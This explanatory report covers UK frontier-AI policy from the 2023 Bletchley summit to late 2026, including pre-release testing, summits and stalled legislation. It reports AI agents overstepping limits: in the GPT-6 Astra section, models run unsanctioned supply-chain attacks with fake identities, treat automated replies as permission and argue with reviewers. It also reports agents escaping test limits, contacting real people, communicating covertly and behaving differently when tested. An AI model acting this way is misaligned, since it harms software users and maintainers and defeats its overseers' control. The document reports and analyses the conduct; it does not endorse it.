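The summit's job was to get governments to recognise the risks and companies to open their models to testing. It could not run tests itself, so the Taskforce, and then the AI Safety Institute, was to supply the people and the tests. Under the testing statement, the Institute's first milestone was to have its tests ready in time for the models due in 2024.

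The Taskforce's researchers opened the summit's roundtables on risk with the demonstrations they had been preparing. In one, a model gave less ambitious advice when the person asking seemed to be working class. Emran Mian, the senior civil servant who gave evidence alongside Clifford, conceded that much of this early work had not been peer reviewed. But the demonstrations gave ministers something specific to discuss, and the example about class answered critics who thought the summit would ignore everyday harms.

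The public agreement left most of the practical details to private contracts. Clifford told MPs that the Institute was still negotiating access with the first three companies, and that commercial secrets and security made the documents very complex. The general principle was that testers should get a model in the same form as the public would. If a company planned to release a chatbot, access through a chat window would be enough. If it planned to let anyone download the whole model, or let customers retrain it on their own data, the government would need to test that version too. If a model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can shut down a chatbot that uses it but cannot take back copies that people have already downloaded.

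### A scientific report and two more summits

The report on the science of AI was a more definite commitment, partly because Britain could do much of the work itself. Sunak had proposed it in his October speech, inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate science for governments. The UK government's *"State of the Science" Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) confirms that Britain had commissioned Bengio to chair the report and would provide the secretariat. The participating countries would nominate experts to an advisory panel. The report would summarise existing research without recommending policies.

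Bell asked whether a report that needed the agreement of 28 countries would be out of date as soon as it appeared. Clifford said this was why the organisers had pushed for another summit in six months instead of a year. Bengio had agreed to finish in time, and the report would appear just before the next generation of models. The ban on recommendations made agreement easier, since China and the United States could accept a summary of the evidence without accepting each other's policies.

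South Korea agreed to co-host what the UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023) calls a "mini virtual summit" within six months, and France agreed to host the next in-person summit after a year. Clifford listed these agreements among the summit's main results because they would keep the subject on the international agenda. When Bell asked whether the later summits would focus on safety, Clifford said the hosts would decide, although they had accepted the idea on that basis.

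### How people received it

The most favourable independent assessment was *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, by Matthew Gill, an analyst at the Institute for Government. Gill thought the results were close to the best anyone could have expected two weeks earlier, though the summit's aims had been narrow. He was less impressed by Sunak's interview with Musk, broadcast on Musk's social media platform after the summit. Sunak did not challenge Musk's claims about work becoming optional, and he sought Musk's approval for inviting China. Gill also thought Britain's influence might already have peaked, since most of the leading companies were American and other governments were starting to take over. In his view, governments were "still playing catch-up" with the companies.

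The organisers invited only selected civil society representatives. Some groups complained that they had been left out, and even some of the invited representatives felt excluded. Vidushi Marda, who works in Bangalore for the non-profit REAL ML, told Perrigo that the important decisions were "pretty opaque to us, even though we are in the room". She also asked why most of the civil society delegates at a global discussion came from Britain and the United States. Roughly three-quarters of the academic and civil society organisations on the guest list were British or American.

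Mian told the committee that the press had exaggerated the division between groups worried about present harms and groups worried about future catastrophes. The government had held events before the summit with the Royal Society, the British Academy and others. He was right that its guests did not all belong to one side. The AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, which focus on harms AI already causes, were on the same guest list as the Centre for AI Safety. But inviting people with different views did not address Marda's other complaint, that the delegates had little influence over the main decisions.

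Amba Kak, the AI Now Institute's executive director, accused the industry of capturing the whole conversation. She feared that companies would help write rules that protected their own position, though she welcomed the late addition of more immediate risks to the agenda. Clifford rejected the charge of capture when he appeared before MPs. He said the burden of testing would fall on a few very large companies, and small businesses using their models would benefit from knowing somebody had checked them. This reasonably answered the fear that safety rules would crush start-ups, but it didn't address Kak's worry about who set the agenda. The companies had helped shape the testing agreement that applied to them.

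Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture and thinks AI could threaten human survival, was much more positive. He praised Britain for bringing so many senior people together, though he saw the summit as a place to lay the groundwork for policy rather than make it. Outside the gates, protesters from Pause AI wanted companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Inflection AI, disagreed with them but said the industry might have to consider a pause within about five years.

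One of the hardest disagreements was over open models. Supporters thought open models would prevent a few companies from controlling the technology and make safety research easier. Opponents feared that dangerous abilities would spread irreversibly. Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience said the summit had covered too many subjects to make much progress on the issue, although many people in her discussions wanted a more nuanced approach than choosing between open and closed.

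### The questions from MPs

Clifford and Mian appeared before the committee on 8 November, six days after the summit. The MPs were generally friendly about the summit and much tougher on the government's plans at home. The King's Speech on 7 November, which set out the government's programme of new laws, had not included an AI bill, although the committee had recommended one. Tracey Crouch asked why. Mian replied that the government had seen no evidence that existing regulators lacked the powers they needed and would keep the question under review.

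Greg Clark, the committee's chair, tested this answer with an example. An election was approaching, and Sunak and Musk had just discussed deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, recordings or videos. Clark asked if the Electoral Commission had the powers to stop them disrupting the campaign. Mian did not know, and said the government was still considering the question. Clark thought it would be a remarkable coincidence if a technology changing so quickly required no change to any regulator's powers. Clifford suggested that, apart from the most powerful general-purpose models, AI mostly made familiar problems larger, so regulators needed more staff and skills rather than new laws. Clark accepted that this might be true but wanted the government to check.

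Clifford made an exception for the most powerful models, for which the government was relying on the companies' voluntary agreement. The Labour Party, then in opposition, had already promised on the last day of the summit that, if elected, it would legally require AI companies to submit new models for independent safety tests before release.

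## Were the summit's promises kept?

By late 2026, Britain and its partners had kept the promises they could carry out themselves. The scientific report had appeared and the summits had continued. Companies let the Institute test some models before release, but only after a slow start, and the law never required them to. Labour had promised to create such a legal duty but had not produced a bill.

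### Testing before release

The companies soon hesitated. In February 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that they wanted to know what the Institute's tests would involve, how long they would take and what would happen if testers found a risk. These were reasonable questions, since the Bletchley text answered none of them. In April, Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not let the Institute test their newest models before release, and that only Google DeepMind had come close to doing so. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that such testing was a nice idea but very hard to put into practice. Nick Clegg of Meta objected to companies repeating the tests in every country.

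That February, the government had announced that testing of unreleased models had begun. Both accounts could be true if the Institute had started with only one company's models.

Access improved later that year. Anthropic gave the Institute its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model before releasing it in June. In the autumn the Institute and its new American counterpart jointly tested an updated version of that model, and then OpenAI's o1, each before its release. The British government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December. These memoranda record what each side intends to do, and either side can abandon them.

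In October 2026 ministers were still working to keep this access. The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) that the government had spent the previous few weeks negotiating "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. It had been talking to both the companies and the American government. He confirmed that the Institute was now testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The weeks of talks suggest that access was still not secure almost three years after Bletchley.

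### The test of GPT-6 Astra

The Institute's test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which followed an accident in the Institute's own work, is the best recent example of what it can do with early access. In late July 2026, during routine tests of hacking ability, AI agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. According to *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026), they also invented online identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. Nobody had asked them to do this. The Institute published an account of the incident within about a week.

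The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a test of whether the model would attempt a supply-chain attack when told only to complete a cyber security evaluation. In such an attack, malicious code in a shared project can reach everyone whose software depends on it. The Institute used a tool called Petri, in which other language models simulate the outside world, so that nothing the model did could reach a real system. It also had OpenAI's cyber classifiers turned off to see what the model would attempt without these filters, which are designed to block unauthorised hacking.

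GPT-6 Astra carried out a complete supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs in UK AISI simulations. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did, though on a smaller set of tests. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) describes a typical run, in which the model chose an outside project, wrote malicious code for it and created fake people to submit the code for review. Sometimes the model first sent in harmless contributions to build trust, or argued against reviewers who had correctly spotted the problem.

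The model often sent requests for permission before attacking. The only reply available was an automated message telling it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval even after noting that no human had written it. In the ten scenarios most likely to set off the behaviour, complete attacks fell from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49 when the testers told the model plainly that anything not listed was out of bounds.

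The Institute's main caution was that the model may have recognised the simulation and behaved differently as a result, perhaps attacking more readily because the victims were not real. But the agents in July had targeted an open-source project outside any simulation, so the behaviour is unlikely to be purely a product of artificial tests.

This was much better access than the Taskforce had in 2023. Ordinary customers cannot switch off OpenAI's classifiers. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, has separate entries for the Institute's evaluations of the model's alignment (how far it behaves as its developers intend) and of how well people can monitor it.

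The Institute still has no right to demand a model, a particular version of it, or more time to examine it. If it finds a danger, it can tell the developer and ministers, and it can publish its findings, but the developer decides whether to fix the model, delay it or release it anyway. OpenAI's decision to release GPT-6 Astra may well have been defensible, since the public version has safeguards that the testers had removed. The Institute published its detailed results on 28 September, 25 days after the date on OpenAI's system card.

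On 1 December the Institute reported more striking results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that had been its hardest test of hacking ability. Such networks usually contain a deliberate weakness for the model to find. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says that Zero Energy had no deliberate weakness and that its design had been through a security review. Both Astra models got through it, again with their safeguards disabled.

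### The scientific report

Of the summit's promises, governments most fully kept the one to produce a report on the science of AI. Yoshua Bengio's team published an interim version in May 2024, in time for the Seoul summit, as Clifford had told MPs it would. The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report*, came out on 29 January 2025. Bengio chaired it, 96 experts contributed, and 30 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD nominated members of its advisory panel.

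The first edition of the International AI Safety Report described an "evidence dilemma" that bears directly on Sunak's case for waiting. Governments that act before they have good evidence may adopt useless or harmful rules, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, the danger may arrive first. The report left governments to decide which mistake would be worse.

The writers evidently shared Aaron Bell's worry that the report would date quickly, because they issued two short updates in October and November 2025 instead of waiting a full year to revise it. The second full edition, by more than 100 experts, followed in February 2026. It found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which makes the results of pre-release testing less reliable. The Institute ran into this problem with GPT-6 Astra seven months later. By then the report was out of date on what models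 could do, because the writers had finished it before developers released any of the models the Institute tested that autumn.

### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

The governments at Bletchley also promised to keep meeting, and they did. But each host chose its own subject, and safety became a smaller part of the agenda.

| Summit | Stated subject | Who signed the main text |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Safety of frontier AI | 28 countries and the European Union, including the United States and China |
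| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Leaders' declaration: ten countries and the European Union. Ministers' statement: 27 countries and the European Union, without China |
| Paris, February 2025 | "Action": AI in the public interest, work, innovation, trust and governance | About 60 countries and organisations, including China and India, but neither the United Kingdom nor the United States |
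| New Delhi, February 2026 | "Impact": development, access and economic benefit | 88 countries and organisations, including the United States, China and the United Kingdom |

The Seoul summit stayed closest to the original purpose, and it went further by securing company commitments more definite than anything in the Bletchley text. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a plan for managing severe risks, to say what level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. One of the sixteen was Zhipu, a Chinese developer, so the "two separate universes" Clifford described were not completely separate. However, each company set its own limit, and no outside body could enforce it.

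The French government called its meeting the AI Action Summit and devoted much of it to investment and public benefit. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned against heavy regulation in his speech. The final statement called for inclusive and sustainable AI. China signed it, but Britain, which had started the series of summits, refused. The prime minister's spokesman said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with the harder questions about national security. Because the United States had also refused, some critics suspected that Britain was following Washington, which the government denied. Britain's stated reason is at least consistent with the summit it had hosted 15 months earlier, which was mainly about the security risks that the Paris text left out.

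Britain and the United States both signed again in New Delhi. The Indian government had focused the event on access to AI and its uses in poorer countries. More countries signed the declaration than at any earlier summit, and it was easy to agree to because it relied on voluntary co-operation and required little of governments. Some guests at Bletchley had wanted the voluntary commitments turned into law, but none of the three later summits did this.

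The summits kept the subject on the international agenda and gave each edition of Bengio's report an audience and a deadline. But after Seoul they mattered less and less to the work of examining models, which depended more on the Institute's own dealings with companies and with the American government.

### From safety to security

On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit closed, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. The Institute also gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office. The new focus partly reversed the earlier widening of the Institute's work and brought it closer to the national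 security interests of its first advisory board.

The Institute grew under each of its names. Hogarth had ten frontier experts in 2023, and by October 2026 Narayan counted more than 100 technical specialists. The Institute's website has listed a budget of £66 million a year and priority use of public supercomputers. That budget is large for a government research team but far smaller than what a leading company spends on a single generation of models.

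After becoming prime minister in July 2026, Andy Burnham merged the Institute's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with the business department. He also returned responsibility for digital policy to the culture department, as Civil Service World reported in *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026). The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) presents the wider reorganisation as a way to build "a stronger, more strategic centre", but Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, wrote that Burnham had scattered technology policy across government.

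Responsibility for AI security moved towards the centre of government. Narayan works from the Cabinet Office and reports to Parliament on the Institute's work. In September the Cabinet Office announced that Jade Leung, an early recruit to the Taskforce, would be the Institute's vice-chair. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) also names her as security adviser to a new AI Taskforce, which reports directly to the prime minister. In December the Institute's website still described it as part of the old science department, more than four months after Burnham had merged that department into another.

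Being closer to the prime minister probably helps the Institute get a response from a company's chief executive, but it adds nothing to the Institute's legal powers. In November 2024, Kyle said he would make the Institute a more independent, arm's-length body in the same law that would make the companies' testing promises binding. Without that law, the Institute remains an ad hoc body, and the 2026 reorganisation showed how easily a new prime minister can rearrange everything around it.

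### The law that did not arrive

Labour won the July 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech on 17 July was vaguer, saying the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", and the accompanying list of bills did not include one on AI. That November Kyle said he expected to legislate within a year. In 2025 newspapers reported repeated delays, first because ministers wanted to stay aligned with the new Trump administration and then because they were considering a broader bill that would also cover copyright.

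By early December 2026 the government had not introduced a bill on frontier AI developers. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, had twice introduced a private member's bill to create an AI regulator, but such bills rarely pass without government support.

In 2023 officials had seen no need for new powers over AI, but for a few weeks in the autumn of 2026 a change looked possible. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported on 4 September that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threatened national security. Britain still relied on its existing laws and regulators, but "we should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient," a government spokesperson said in *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026).

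It did not lead to a clear decision. Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons committee responsible for business and science, wrote to ask what the government intended. In his reply of 23 September, Narayan (2026) denied sending Cabinet colleagues a letter on AI regulation the week before and said he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Two weeks later, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree how far rules should go or which risks they should cover.

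The nearest thing to a binding rule was an AI amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which sets security duties for essential services such as energy, health and drinking water. The government tabled the amendment on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and stop them recurring. After consultation with industry, ministers would set the details in secondary legislation, which they write under powers that an Act gives them.

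Smith (2026), in the critical comment piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the clause much more broadly. On her account, ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require developers to test their own models and punish those that refused. If an energy company or a data centre used a model, its developer could come under the bill as a critical supplier. She also complained that ministers had added the clause so late that Parliament had only one real chance to examine it. The two descriptions are compatible, because a short clause with a modest purpose can still give ministers broad powers to fill in the details. Even on Smith's reading, the bill would cover a developer because an essential service relied on its model, whereas most pre-release testing happens before anyone relies on the model. The Commons considered the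 Lords' changes to the bill on 24 November, and four days later Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) still described it as going through Parliament.

On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal duty to test models before release. He said it was not as easy as "pass a law and these risks will go away" (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He worried mainly that companies might respond by keeping their best models out of Britain. He also argued that no country could pass such a law alone (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). Officials had a narrower fear, that the Institute might lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created. Days before Reynolds spoke, the head of the intelligence service MI6, Blaise Metreweli,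 had called for testing before release to become the norm.

Reynolds was right that Britain has little leverage, since it has no leading developer of general-purpose models. Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms on which companies sell AI in Britain. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that found developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the European Union. The EU has had binding rules for the most capable models since August 2025, including a duty to evaluate them, and the great majority of models still reached it on time. Older laws on privacy or competition may account for some of the EU's figure, since 7% of releases were delayed or withheld in Britain, which had no frontier AI law. But these figures cover only products on public sale, and a company could keep selling a model in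 Britain while quietly ending the Institute's early access to the next one.

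## What did the government announce in 2026, and is it an emergency committee?

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wanted Britain to set up a committee for AI along the lines of COBR, *The Observer* reported on 24 May 2026 (Clarke, 2026, *UK needs to form Cobra committee for AI, says Anthropic co-founder*). Ministers could do this without a law on frontier AI, and no such law was in sight. Clark was in Oxford at the time to give a lecture.

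He thought people were in denial about the benefits and risks of AI, which he expected to change the economy and the way people work, think and deal with one another. He admitted he had no idea what those changes would be, but wanted planning for the disruption to start anyway. He also expected that by the end of 2028, AI systems would be able to design their own successors without human input, a process called recursive self-improvement.

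In June he told the BBC's *Newsnight* that the AI industry "has a gas pedal, but it doesn't have a brake pedal", according to a BBC report that MyJoyOnline republished. He wanted people to be able to slow the technology through government policy, and thought new regulations would eventually be necessary.

A committee like COBR would help with only some of this. If AI changes the labour market over several years, ministers need a long-term plan, and a body that meets during the acute phase of a crisis is poorly suited to writing one. If an AI system starts improving itself, ministers may have to act within hours, which is what COBR is for, but COBR has no power to order a company to stop training a model.

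Clark's company had an interest in how the government saw AI. Clarke wrote that Anthropic's valuation would probably pass $900 billion within months, and a prediction that AI will soon design its own successors implies that Anthropic's products will become more powerful. A committee without legal powers would not restrict the company. Anthropic also had good connections in British politics, with Rishi Sunak as a paid adviser. But self-interest does not fully explain the proposal, because an effective brake would slow Anthropic as well as its rivals.

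### AI moves to the centre of government

Andy Burnham's first AI announcement as prime minister was about growth. On 24 July he launched an AI Taskforce to transform public services and spread prosperity across the country. The press release, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, cites the Vaccine Taskforce as a model, as ministers did in 2023. It says the Vaccine Taskforce showed that a unit with enough power and clear accountability to the prime minister can achieve extraordinary things.

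The new Taskforce's lines of accountability are more complicated. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser from 2018 to 2023 and a leading figure in the vaccine programme, chairs it and reports directly to Burnham. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, leads it. Its staff report to Narayan and to the cabinet secretary, Antonia Romeo, the country's most senior civil servant. They work in a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, alongside Louise Haigh, the First Secretary of State. These arrangements give the Taskforce plenty of access to the prime minister, but the press release does not cover what happens if Vallance and Narayan disagree.

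Narayan also gained the right to attend Cabinet, where he could take part in discussions without being a full member. Before the change, a secretary of state with a whole department to run would normally have raised AI issues there. Narayan could now do so himself, and he said that AI was "now at the UK Cabinet's table".

In the same announcement, the government moved responsibility for the AI Security Institute into the prime minister's new office. This left fewer steps between a worrying test result and the people who could act on it. It also put the Institute in the same office as the team promoting AI across the public sector, so ministers there would have to weigh the Institute's warnings against their own plans for growth. The July press release does not mention AI emergencies.

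### AI agents exceed their instructions

Over the summer, companies and the Institute disclosed several incidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. In August, Narayan defended Britain's voluntary testing arrangements but did not rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). On 4 September the Commons science committee asked him for an update. Its letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), refers to OpenAI agents that had escaped the limits of a test in July.

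Three days later, Narayan (2026) gave Parliament the government's account in *Artificial intelligence update*. OpenAI, Anthropic and the Institute had each reported similar incidents. People gave an agent a task, usually with some rules, and left it to work for hours or days, and the agent did something they had not expected. Some agents got round technical controls or reached real systems outside the test. Others set up their own ways of communicating, in one case among hundreds of agents over several days, or tried to persuade real people to do things for them.

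Narayan stressed that all the incidents began in testing or development. In some cases the testers had deliberately reduced the safeguards. In others they had set impossible tasks, or had told the models they were in a simulation, and the models kept acting as if they were in one after reaching the real internet. He thought existing good practice, combined with thorough monitoring, would "almost certainly" have prevented the incidents.

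But he also told Parliament that every affected organisation had met its own country's cyber security standards. The two statements are consistent if he mainly meant good practice by the people running the agents. In that case, an organisation can meet those standards and still be harmed because someone else failed to contain an agent. The government would also depend on whoever was running the agent to report what had happened, as OpenAI and Anthropic had done that summer.

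Narayan said in the statement that the government had committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI and biological risks and the other to build a "UK Government agentic AI incident response capability". He did not say how the government would divide the money between them. As one reason for urgency, he cited the Institute's finding in May that the length of hacking tasks the best models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were well ahead of that trend.

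### A plan for AI incidents

On 12 October Narayan told Parliament more about how the government would respond to a serious incident. He wanted officials to find out quickly what had gone wrong, contain the danger and help the people affected. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, was working on plans with the Institute and the culture department, which Burnham had recently put in charge of digital policy. Narayan described these as first steps, so the "specialist capability" in his statement was still something the government intended to build.

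The government built it to respond quickly. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), a major incident involving agents could unfold faster and spread wider than the incidents governments normally prepare for. From the second day of a crisis, COBR's suggested timetable has ministers meeting seven hours after the day begins. That may be soon enough for a flood, but an agent can copy files or attack another system many times in seven hours. A useful plan would therefore have to let officials act before ministers meet.

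The October plan also partly filled a gap in the existing system. The government classes AI as a chronic risk, and it assigns no lead department to chronic risks. In the statement, Narayan named three organisations that would help with an incident, but did not say which of them would be in charge.

Narayan announced several measures to make incidents less likely or less harmful. Government teams in two pilot programmes had used AI to find and deal with 1,352 weaknesses in 18 departments' software, and he urgently extended the work. He wanted organisations to report near misses so that others could learn from them. He also wanted British hardware companies to help develop ways to verify AI developers' claims about their systems, because the developers' word alone may not be enough to judge the risks.

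In a speech at Imperial College London the same day, he promised to use every power the government had and to legislate "wherever necessary". He told AI companies, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." For most models this was advice, since nobody in government had the job of deciding whether a company's controls were adequate.

### The Institute's warning

On Sunday 29 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham received a four-page letter from Henry de Zoete, director of the AI Security Institute, and Nate Burnikell, its director of research. They told him that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham's office published the letter the next afternoon.

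ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026) summarises the companies' figures in the letter. OpenAI reported that for each day its average researcher worked, AI agents under that researcher's direction did almost six eight-hour days of work, up from half a day at the start of the year. The agents could finish nearly half of multi-hour research tasks without help. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development while people supervised, up from less than 1% in February. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI's agents did work that the company valued at about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares.

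These companies profit when investors believe AI is advancing quickly, so it helps that the letter also drew on an outside estimate. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, used internal data to estimate that models were improving about twice as fast as before. That is a very large change, but it is much smaller than the twelvefold rise in agents' work at OpenAI, which suggests that more work by agents does not bring an equal increase in progress.

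The Institute worried that methods for controlling AI might not improve at the same rate. Faisal reported that De Zoete and Burnikell knew of no method that could guarantee a model would always behave as its developers wanted. They found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on much more capable systems. The number of agents also makes it hard for people to check what each one is doing. About 30,000 were working at once on Anthropic's internal platform, according to ai-monitor.

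The letter's writers were highly uncertain whether AI could build more capable AI without any human involvement. They believed, also with high uncertainty, that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They warned that evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way" (quoted in Self, 2026, *Burnham*).

That last point is a good argument for setting up some kind of committee early. COBR meets once the government has recognised that something has gone wrong, or is about to. If the evidence arrives late, ministers who have never discussed recursive self-improvement will have to learn about it and decide what to do in the same meeting.

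### What Burnham told MPs

On the afternoon of 30 November, Burnham gave evidence for the first time as prime minister to the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of House of Commons select committees. The session began with a different AI problem, an attack the previous Friday on the computer systems of the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and state pensions.

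In the Liaison Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack indicated that the attackers had used AI tools. The department had followed a rehearsed plan and taken services offline to protect people's data. Regular payments continued, but claimants could not use the website to make or update a claim. Investigators had found no evidence that the attackers had taken personal data. Burnham had ordered an investigation into the cause and a quick review of every department's cyber defences.

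Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee, then asked about companies using AI to improve AI. Burnham replied that he wanted that day to mark "the start of a new conversation about AI", and read out two passages from the Institute's letter. He added that recursive self-improvement seemed to have "come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) attributes those words to the Institute, but in the official transcript they are Burnham's own comment on the letter, and they sound rather more certain than the passages he read.

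Burnham also said organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the NCSC in November than in the previous six months combined. He did not want to alarm people, and expected AI to bring large gains in health research and productivity. He credited Sunak with setting up the Institute, which he called "a global asset".

In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Byrne (2026) asked whether the companies would accept the principles Burnham was proposing. He pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report about how it used AI. Burnham did not address the redactions directly, but said he had spoken to leading figures at the companies, including Anthropic, and that some wanted governments to intervene because they too were worried about the pace.

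Burnham's office said he had spoken on the Saturday to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and planned to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI within days. He had asked Amodei and Hassabis what they were seeing in their own research, how worried they were and what governments should do. Asking them was sensible, because the companies know things about their unreleased models that nobody else does, but it meant that the companies provided much of the evidence for a policy intended to control them.

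### Four guardrails and a Manchester Compact

Burnham called for international agreement on four "guardrails". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets them out, and in summary they are:

1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly to governments and the public.
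3. Independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.
4. AI serves good purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The first guardrail is the hardest to meet. The Institute had just told Burnham that nobody knows how to make a model consistently do what its developers intend. Taken literally, the guardrail would rule out models that companies already sell. Its second half is easier to meet, because a company can monitor a model and switch it off even if it cannot guarantee the model's behaviour. But people must notice the problem in time, which is hard when thousands of agents are working at once.

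The second and third guardrails are easier to turn into rules. For example, governments could require companies to report certain incidents by a deadline or to give inspectors access to their systems. Burnham suggested in his evidence that independent experts might work inside the AI companies, an idea missing from his office's version. Inspectors on the premises could see how a company uses AI in its own research, which can't be learned from testing only the finished model before release.

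The fourth guardrail is partly about who gets to use powerful AI models. Burnham told MPs that developers should concentrate these models in the hands of "good actors". He did not explain what this would mean for models that anyone can download, although how to treat such models was one of the most difficult disagreements at Bletchley.

Burnham hopes to include the guardrails in a "Manchester Compact", an agreement among members of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies. Britain takes over the group's presidency for 2027 at a meeting in Miami. Before that meeting, the Institute is to publish details of new international standards for members to discuss. Burnham also offered the Institute's expertise to other countries.

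The G20 includes the United States and China, the two countries with the most advanced AI companies, so an agreement there could cover most frontier AI. But its members disagree about much else, and the British hosts have a year to find a text they can all accept. The leaders' summit is not until November 2027, and Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait that long to act, according to The Straits Times. If models keep improving at close to the rate in the Institute's letter, developers may have already replaced the systems the text covers by the time negotiators finish it.

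Some of the preparation was happening outside the usual diplomatic meetings. The King had brought leading AI developers together at Dumfries House in Scotland that autumn. Burnham told MPs that another session would follow at the palace, building on work at Ditchley Park, an Oxfordshire country house that hosts private policy conferences.

### The AI Cabinet Committee

The same press release announced the AI Cabinet Committee in a single sentence. Burnham will chair it, and its purpose is "to unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely". The announcement does not give the other members' names, the terms of reference or the frequency of meetings. It also does not explain how the committee will work with the AI Taskforce, which already directs the government's AI strategy and reports to the same prime minister.

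Those details could affect what the committee discusses and decides. If the home secretary and defence secretary are members, it will be better placed to discuss attacks and loss of control. If most members run economic departments, it will probably spend more time on growth. The terms of reference would show whether ministers can use the committee to decide how to respond to a dangerous model, or only to discuss general policy. Governments usually publish the membership of Cabinet committees but keep their papers and minutes confidential, so outsiders may never know how much time this one spends on safety.

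Judging by its stated purpose, the AI Cabinet Committee is not an emergency committee. It is supposed to pursue AI's benefits as well as manage its risks, whereas COBR exists to respond to crises. The announcement does not mention COBR or change how it works, so COBR would presumably still handle a sudden AI crisis.

| | COBR | AI Cabinet Committee | AI incident capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Directing the response to an emergency | Opportunities and safe management of AI | Responding when AI agents cause serious harm |
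| Who leads it | Usually the prime minister, a Cabinet Office minister or the lead department's secretary of state | The prime minister | No leader named in the October statement |
| Who takes part | Ministers and officials, depending on the crisis | Ministers, not named in the announcement | The NCSC, the Institute and the culture department are developing the plans |
| When it works | During the acute phase of a crisis | As a standing committee | During and after an incident |
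| Position on 30 November 2026 | Already operating | Newly announced | Funded, with plans still in progress |

The incident capability that Narayan described in October is much closer to crisis response. Its job is to find out what an agent has done and contain the damage, and officials would need to do both before COBR could make good decisions. Its remit, harm from AI agents, is narrower than COBR's, so it might have had no role in the DWP attack if people had used AI tools to carry it out themselves.

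The attack shows how the different bodies might divide the work. By Burnham's account, the DWP used its own plan to protect its systems in the first hours, as departments normally do in a crisis. An AI Cabinet Committee would have been more useful the following week, when ministers had to decide whether other departments were vulnerable and who should pay to protect them.

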